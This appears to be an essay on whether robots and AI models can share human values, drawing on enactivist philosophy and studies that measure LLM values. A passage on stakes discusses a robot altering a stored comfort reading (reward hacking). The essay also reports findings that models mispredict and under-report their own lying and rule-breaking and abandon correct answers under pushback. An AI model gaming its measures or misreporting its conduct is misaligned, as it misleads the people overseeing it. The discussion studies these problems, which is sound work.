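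The motor played back a partner's behaviour without adapting as a partner would, so a more responsive machine might have done better. Jun Tani's group has been building robots that adapt to a partner. *Towards hybrid primary intersubjectivity* (Chame, Ahmadi and Tani, 2020) describes software that lets a person and a simulated robot share control of a movement. The robot pursues a movement it has predicted but also gives way to the person's actions. Chame and colleagues want to study the interaction between two such different partners, rather than how well the robot can stand in for a human.

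Suppose the visitor includes the home robot in the joke about the brother. She says that it's cold in here and winks at the robot, and it fetches the brother's coat. So far, she has treated it as a participant, but it could have responded this way just by following a rule about winks. Then one evening a salesman won't leave, nobody mentions the cold, and the robot brings the salesman his coat. If the host and the visitor laugh and start using the remark about the cold for salesmen too, the robot has changed what the joke means. It has taken part in making the meaning, at least in a modest sense, which the recording robot in the corner never did.

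People's responses matter, because the robot could not have changed the joke if nobody had laughed. But responses alone are not enough. The host and the visitor could wink at a coat stand every evening, and it would never contribute anything. The robot has to be able to do something new that fits the joke, and to adjust if nobody finds salesmen funny.

Fuchs would say that the robot still lacks feeling, because it isn't amused and never wanted the salesman to leave. If he is right, the host and the visitor are sharing their amusement only with each other. The robot could still share in the practice, and that may be all they need from it for knowing when to fetch a coat. Its lack of feeling would matter more if the visitor fell ill and came to rely on its seeming concern for her.

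## What would count as sharing human value orientations

If the visitor did fall ill, she would want the robot not only to fetch a coat at the right time but also to put her comfort above a tidy room, even in circumstances nobody had foreseen. People might then say that the robot shared their values, but that could mean anything from choosing the same thermostat setting to arguing about the setting as a family member would.

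Engineers who want a machine to share human values mostly try to give it the right objective. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon thinks this skips a step, because people work out what the problem is before they solve it. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without thinking to mention that he wanted to eat, and he starved because his food turned to gold too.

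The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn by watching them. Such a machine would ask permission and let people switch it off. Cannon replies that Russell still specifies an objective, which is now to discover what people want. The machine will be careful about what it doesn't understand, but it won't necessarily come to understand more.

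Cannon's alternative goes roughly as follows:

1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Beings of similar kinds will therefore share values.
5. So an AI that is similar enough in kind to human beings will share human values.

For Cannon, a similar kind of being would have a body, live in physical and social surroundings like ours, extend its reach with tools, and have to keep itself alive. He says such an AI would have an aligned problem-space, which he distinguishes from aligned solutions. In the cold room, the robot and the host might disagree about whether to shut the window or fetch a blanket, but both would see that the visitor was cold and that this was the problem to solve.

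The fourth step is the weak one. People have different values, so values must depend on upbringing and circumstances as well as on what kind of being someone is, and these could differ greatly between a person and a robot built like one. Small differences in kind may also have large effects. Chimpanzees and bonobos are very closely related, but chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups and bonobos hardly ever seem to. Cannon himself says that similarity guarantees nothing, and gives the example of people threatening one another with nuclear weapons.

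Cannon places approaches to alignment on a spectrum of "bandwidth". In low-bandwidth alignment, a machine reasons as people do but gets its values from somebody else's specification. In high-bandwidth alignment, it arrives at its values itself, because it is the kind of being to which the same things matter. He thinks the two are compatible, though the high-bandwidth kind is much harder to achieve.

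He concedes that high-bandwidth alignment also has a drawback. People want AI partly because it is tireless and may find solutions they would never think of, and it loses some of these advantages as it becomes more like them. A robot that felt the cold might notice the draught before the visitor mentioned it, but it would also want the chair by the radiator for itself, and by midnight it might be too tired to sit up with her.

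### Whether similar bodies bring similar values

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but thinks Bostrom is imagining an intelligence without a body. In his view, any machine that we would call intelligent in the full human sense will need a body, and three conditions will then shape its values as they shaped ours:

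- Resources are finite, so each agent has to reckon with others who want the same things.
- Agents need to cooperate with one another to flourish fully.
- They live among tools, buildings, knowledge and customs that they have in common.

Cruz concludes that AIs will probably differ in their values no more than people do.

These conditions give agents the same problems, but agents can solve them in very different ways. Cruz's list of ways to settle a competition for resources includes "literal conflict or deception" as well as dividing the resource. Similar needs can even cause the conflict. Kant tells of Francis I, who declared that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. A robot that needs warmth or electricity would become the visitor's rival whenever there wasn't enough for both.

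The need to cooperate also depends on the balance of power. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us, we might treat them gently but would not think we owed them justice. People are roughly equal in strength, so they usually do better by reaching agreements. A much more capable robot might be able to get what it wanted without anyone's cooperation.

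Human history gives another reason for doubt, since slave-owning societies also had finite resources, extensive cooperation and rich cultures. Cruz himself says that people with these foundations routinely do immoral things, and he claims only that AIs will be aligned with us in the way that we are with one another. This is only modest reassurance for anyone worried about giving a robot more power than a person has.

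He also makes his prediction harder to refute by saying that an intelligence too different from ours won't seem like intelligence to us. On that definition, a very clever machine with alien goals would not refute him, but people would still have to live with it. His argument works better as support for Cannon's aligned problem-space, because a robot that competes with a visitor for the chair by the radiator at least knows what the chair is worth to the visitor.

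### Five criteria

Neither philosopher explains how to find out whether a particular robot shares people's values. Here are five possible criteria, from weak to strong:

1. The robot makes the same choices as people.
2. It makes the same judgements in cases that are new to it.
3. It notices the same things without anyone asking.
4. It has a stake of its own in the outcome.
5. It gives and accepts correction as a participant.

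The order of the criteria is this reference's own, and a life-based enactivist would probably put having a stake last. A robot could meet one of the stronger criteria while failing a weaker one. As an example, suppose the host's robot has spent a year in his house, and he wants to know how far it shares his concern for guests.

### Making the same choices

Over the year, the host has shut the window when visitors were cold and left it open when they found the room stuffy. The robot now makes the same choices as the host when given the same options, so it meets the weakest criterion.

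That is enough for someone who only wants a well-run living room. It is also roughly what models like π0.7 are trained to achieve. Most of the philosophers discussed so far would ask for more, because a machine could fake this result with a long enough list of situations and responses.

To test whether machines share human value orientations, researchers offer people and machines the same options and compare what they pick. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with ten language models and 47 people in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible responses, each expressing one of ten basic values such as security or benevolence. Each question offered four of these responses. They then counted how often each person or model chose each value and calculated the correlation between these counts, from −1 (opposite patterns)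 to 1 (the same pattern).

Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, whether the models came from American or Chinese companies. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but the people's average profile correlated with the models' at 0.99.

This seems to be a problem for Cruz's argument. The people had human bodies and were all born in the United States, yet they disagreed far more than the models, which have no bodies. Some of the disagreement was probably noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, compared with thousands for each model. When people saw a question again with the options reordered, they gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time.

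A correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence of shared values than it seems. Suppose that over 30 decisions, a person favours comfort 12 times, thrift 10 times and tidiness 8 times, while a robot favours them 20, 10 and 0 times. The correlation is exactly 1, because both sets of choices depart from an even split in the same proportions, yet the robot never chose tidiness. Huang and colleagues did find that the models' scores were more extreme than people's. A robot that matches the average person may also fail to suit any individual. If half the guests like 18 °C and half like 22 °C, a robot that always chooses 20 °C will leave all of them slightly uncomfortable.

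### What value questionnaires measure

Asking a model about its values is easier than observing its choices. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists use with people, respondents read descriptions of imaginary individuals, each a sentence or two long, and rate how similar each one is to themselves. Huang and colleagues gave it to the same models and people. The answers correlated only weakly with the choices, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so even people's descriptions of themselves were only a rough guide to what they chose.

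In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire results with what the models tend to say to users. They measured the probability that eight open models assigned to each of five possible replies to 104 real questions. Earlier research had linked many of these replies to particular values, based on how people with those values rated them. Two versions of the value questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking based on the replies were only about 0.3.

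The researchers found that the wording of questionnaire items reveals which value they measure, so a model can recognise the subject and give a respectable answer. When they reworded the items to hide the subject, the models became less consistent. A model could therefore seem firmly committed to kindness because it had recognised several questions about kindness. The comparison is limited because the researchers supplied the replies, and the models might have written something else. But people's questionnaire results did help predict which replies they would identify with, so the two methods measure at least partly related things.

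A model's answers can also depend on details that have nothing to do with values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the possible answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to give the number of its answer or the full text. These changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

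Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct method, in which models chose between job application letters written in different cultural styles. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They got a similar result when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time. They take this to show that the method of asking largely creates such preferences. That may be right, but the neutral answer isn't necessarily the truer one. A father may sincerely say that he has no favourite child and still reach for the same one first in an emergency. A robot that can carry only one person out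 of a burning house won't have a neutral option either.

Findings from 2026 are mixed on whether language models express the same values when the prompt changes. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers measured how training on different mixtures of opinionated text changed what models agreed with. In most cases, the direction of the change reversed when they reversed the order of the options. The answers of other models they tested also depended on the order. But *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated much the same values across different prompts. Agreement was 0.92 when the prompts defined the values abstractly and 0.98 when they defined them through behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the instructions changed questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent and choices in the Reddit scenarios by about 2.5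 per cent.

These results may be compatible, because rewording a question seems to change a model's answers less than changing the order or format of the answer options. This pattern is tentative, since the studies used different measures and models. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that people's survey answers also shift with framing and order, so some instability is compatible with having values. But an answer that reverses when the options are listed in reverse order is very weak evidence of a lasting disposition to find anything worth pursuing.

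### Judging new cases the same way

The host next describes situations the robot has never met, such as a christening in an unheated church or a guest who is too proud to complain. The robot's judgements match the host's, so it passes again and must have learned more than a list.

Predictive-processing theorists come close to accepting this as enough, since they think two agents share a background if they have learned to expect the same things. A good test would use cases that were not in the training data and vary each one in two ways, once by changing a detail that should affect the answer and once by changing a detail that should not. White would add cases in which everyone around the robot was pressing it to abandon its ideal.

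In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and some members of the public to analyse 12 short moral stories from earlier research. About 590 other people then compared the answers without being told which came from a model. The models did as well as the public or better at every part of the task, including weighing considerations and drawing a conclusion. However, the stories may have been in the models' training data, so they may not have been new to the models.

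A robot could pass a better test and still not hold the values its answers express. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the response that best expressed it. The models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average, though only about 83.5 per cent of the time for benevolence and achievement. A model that can work out what a power-hungry person and a kind person would each do about a sick relative doesn't necessarily hold both values. It knows about them in the way an anthropologist knows about other people's values. The models did slightly worse when the researchers told them to act as someone who held the value, but that was still a request to play a part.

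Asking a model what it would do may not reveal which values guide it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models' self-predictions on nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure and breaking rules. When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, the predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The average behaviour of other models, which requires no self-report, was a much better predictor (0.53).

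The models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, and the largest models' self-reports were no more accurate than those of the smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that such answers mostly express a theory of how AI assistants behave. The host therefore has to watch what the robot does rather than rely on its promise to look after his guests.

### Noticing without being asked

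The following week, the visitor says nothing about the cold. She pulls her sleeves over her hands and moves her chair a few inches from the window. The host stops mid-story and shuts the window. The robot has had a clear view of her while dusting the bookcase, and it keeps dusting.

If the host now asks whether she had been comfortable, the robot says that she was probably cold and that somebody should have shut the window. It recognises the cold as a reason to act, as its earlier answers suggested. But in those tests, somebody else had always pointed out the problem. When nobody pointed out her discomfort, the robot did not treat it as a reason to stop dusting.

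This criterion is the closest to Cannon's aligned problem-space, although he thinks an agent would need to be a similar kind of being to meet it fully. To test for it, researchers would give the robot some other job and not ask it any questions. They would also have to count false alarms. If 200 things changed in the room during an evening and four of them mattered, a robot that reported all 200 would miss nothing, but 98 per cent of its reports would be useless. A robot that caught three of the four and raised one false alarm would be much more useful.

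Experiments on moral sensitivity come close to testing this but do not fully test it. In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. They point out that whoever writes an ordinary test story has already identified much of what matters for the reader. For example, the writer might say that someone "stole" a coat and leave out irrelevant details such as the weather.

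Three of the six models were now worse than members of the public at identifying the morally important features. The researchers estimated that assessors would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time with the old stories and 41 per cent with the new ones. The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each story. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

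Newer models seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 moral stories, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. They measured how similar a model's lists of moral features were in the two versions, not whether the answers were right. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated stories. The distractions often changed the number of features listed, but apparently not their general content.

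A model could get this result just by giving the same bland list every time, as the researchers acknowledge. They also caution that success in analysing written cases doesn't establish competence in practice. In both studies, the researchers asked the models for morally relevant features, which implied that there were some to find, so neither study tested whether a model would notice such features unprompted.

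An engineer could make the robot answer that question every ten seconds. It would then have shut the window, but this looks like a trick, because the engineer has still chosen the problem in advance. The robot might miss a guest who was warm enough but had turned pale at the mention of her late husband. If the question were instead whether anything in the room mattered, and the robot usually answered as a considerate person would, the charge of trickery would be much less convincing. People's attention may also depend on a background process like this. The important test is whether the process works for problems that nobody has listed.

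Noticing the same things as someone else doesn't mean sharing their values. A confidence trickster may spot a widow's loneliness as quickly as her best friend does, and both find it relevant, but only the friend wants her to be less lonely.

### Having a stake in the outcome

The trickster has the wrong kind of stake in the widow's life, because he benefits if she trusts him, whether or not she is happy. To share the host's concern, the robot would have to be better off in some way *because* the visitor was warm.

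Life-based enactivists think nothing can matter to a robot unless it has something of its own to lose, though most would not say this is enough for sharing human values. Christov-Moore and colleagues come closer to saying it is enough, because they hope care for others will grow out of an agent's concern for itself. But in Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents learned to help their partner only when their own drive included the partner's drive.

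A robot may protect its battery only so that it can carry out a task someone else gave it. Cannon quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Protecting the battery therefore doesn't show that the robot has a stake of its own.

A more revealing test would separate the visitor's comfort from the robot's record of it. Suppose the robot could either shut the window, which would use much of its battery, or change the stored reading that indicates she is cold. A robot that was only trying to improve the reading would change it. A person who cares about a friend would refuse a pill that made her believe the friend was well, because she wants the friend to *be* well. A robot that reliably shut the window when nobody was watching and it had nothing to gain would at least be aiming at the visitor's comfort rather than at the reading.

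An engineer could fake this too, by adding a rule against altering stored readings. Testers could then give the robot other shortcuts, such as turning the camera away or persuading the visitor to say that she was fine. If the robot avoided all of them, including ones its makers hadn't thought of, a simple rule would be an unlikely explanation. The life-based enactivist could still say that the robot aims at the visitor's comfort but that her comfort doesn't matter to it. Neither behavioural tests nor the robot's own testimony will settle that dispute. Given Blandfort and Pawar's results, a robot's saying "I would hate her to be cold" is poor evidence even of what it will do.

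The dusting robot might pass the test with the stored reading. Once it knew that the visitor was cold, it might drain its battery to help her. It would then be like a devoted husband who never notices that his wife is tired. Most people would say that he shares her values to some extent but ought to pay more attention.

### Giving and accepting correction

Telling the husband to pay more attention assumes that he can be corrected. People who share a value hold one another to it, as Garfinkel's students found when their families took offence. Someone who accepts the value can recognise when he has failed to live up to it, and can tell others when they have. Participatory enactivists and followers of Wittgenstein are the most likely to accept this as enough for sharing a value, because they locate meaning in what people do together. Fuchs would not, since he thinks a robot that apologises means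 it no more than a parrot would.

A test of whether a robot shares people's values has to include unjustified corrections as well as justified ones. Suppose people correct the robot 20 times and are right ten times. A robot that accepts every correction responds properly ten times, and so does one that rejects every correction. If all the corrections were justified, a robot that accepted every one would get a perfect score. The robot should also sometimes correct the people, and they should be able to reply.

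One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests offers some evidence on resisting bad corrections. It measured how often models abandoned a correct answer to an exam-style question when somebody pushed back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject, but it sometimes did. The average for other models predicted fairly well in which subjects a given model would give way most often (0.67), so the habit seems to be largely common to these systems. However, these were questions of fact, and someone who gives up a correct date under pressure may still refuse to be talked into cruelty.

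The test also omits the other half of the criterion, objecting to what someone else has done, which Frank Förster's robot could not do either.

In a single exchange, a robot can fake accepting correction by saying "You're right, I'm sorry" and changing nothing, or fake correcting others by objecting whenever a guest looks unhappy. Testers would therefore have to come back later with a different case. If the robot has understood what it did wrong with the cold visitor, it should do better with a hungry one. If it objects to something the host does, it should also be able to say what would resolve the objection, and drop it if the host has a good reason.

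This criterion allows for disagreement, which makes it more realistic than one that requires the same choices. The host and his brother may never agree about whether a guest's comfort is worth the heating bill, but each understands the other's complaint and feels some need to answer it. A robot with one of White's fixed ideals might agree with the host on every ordinary evening but be unmoved by his objections when they differed. There is also no neutral way to decide which corrections are justified, so testers would have to rely on cases where nearly everyone agrees. A robot is most likely to have learned the expected response in those cases.

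The host might still begin on the evening of the dusting by asking the robot, "Couldn't you see she was freezing?" Two weeks later, another guest fans himself with a magazine, and the robot stops dusting and opens the window. Then one night the host turns the heating off while the visitor is still in her chair, and the robot objects that she will be cold. She explains that she asked him to because she was too hot, and the robot goes back to dusting the bookcase.
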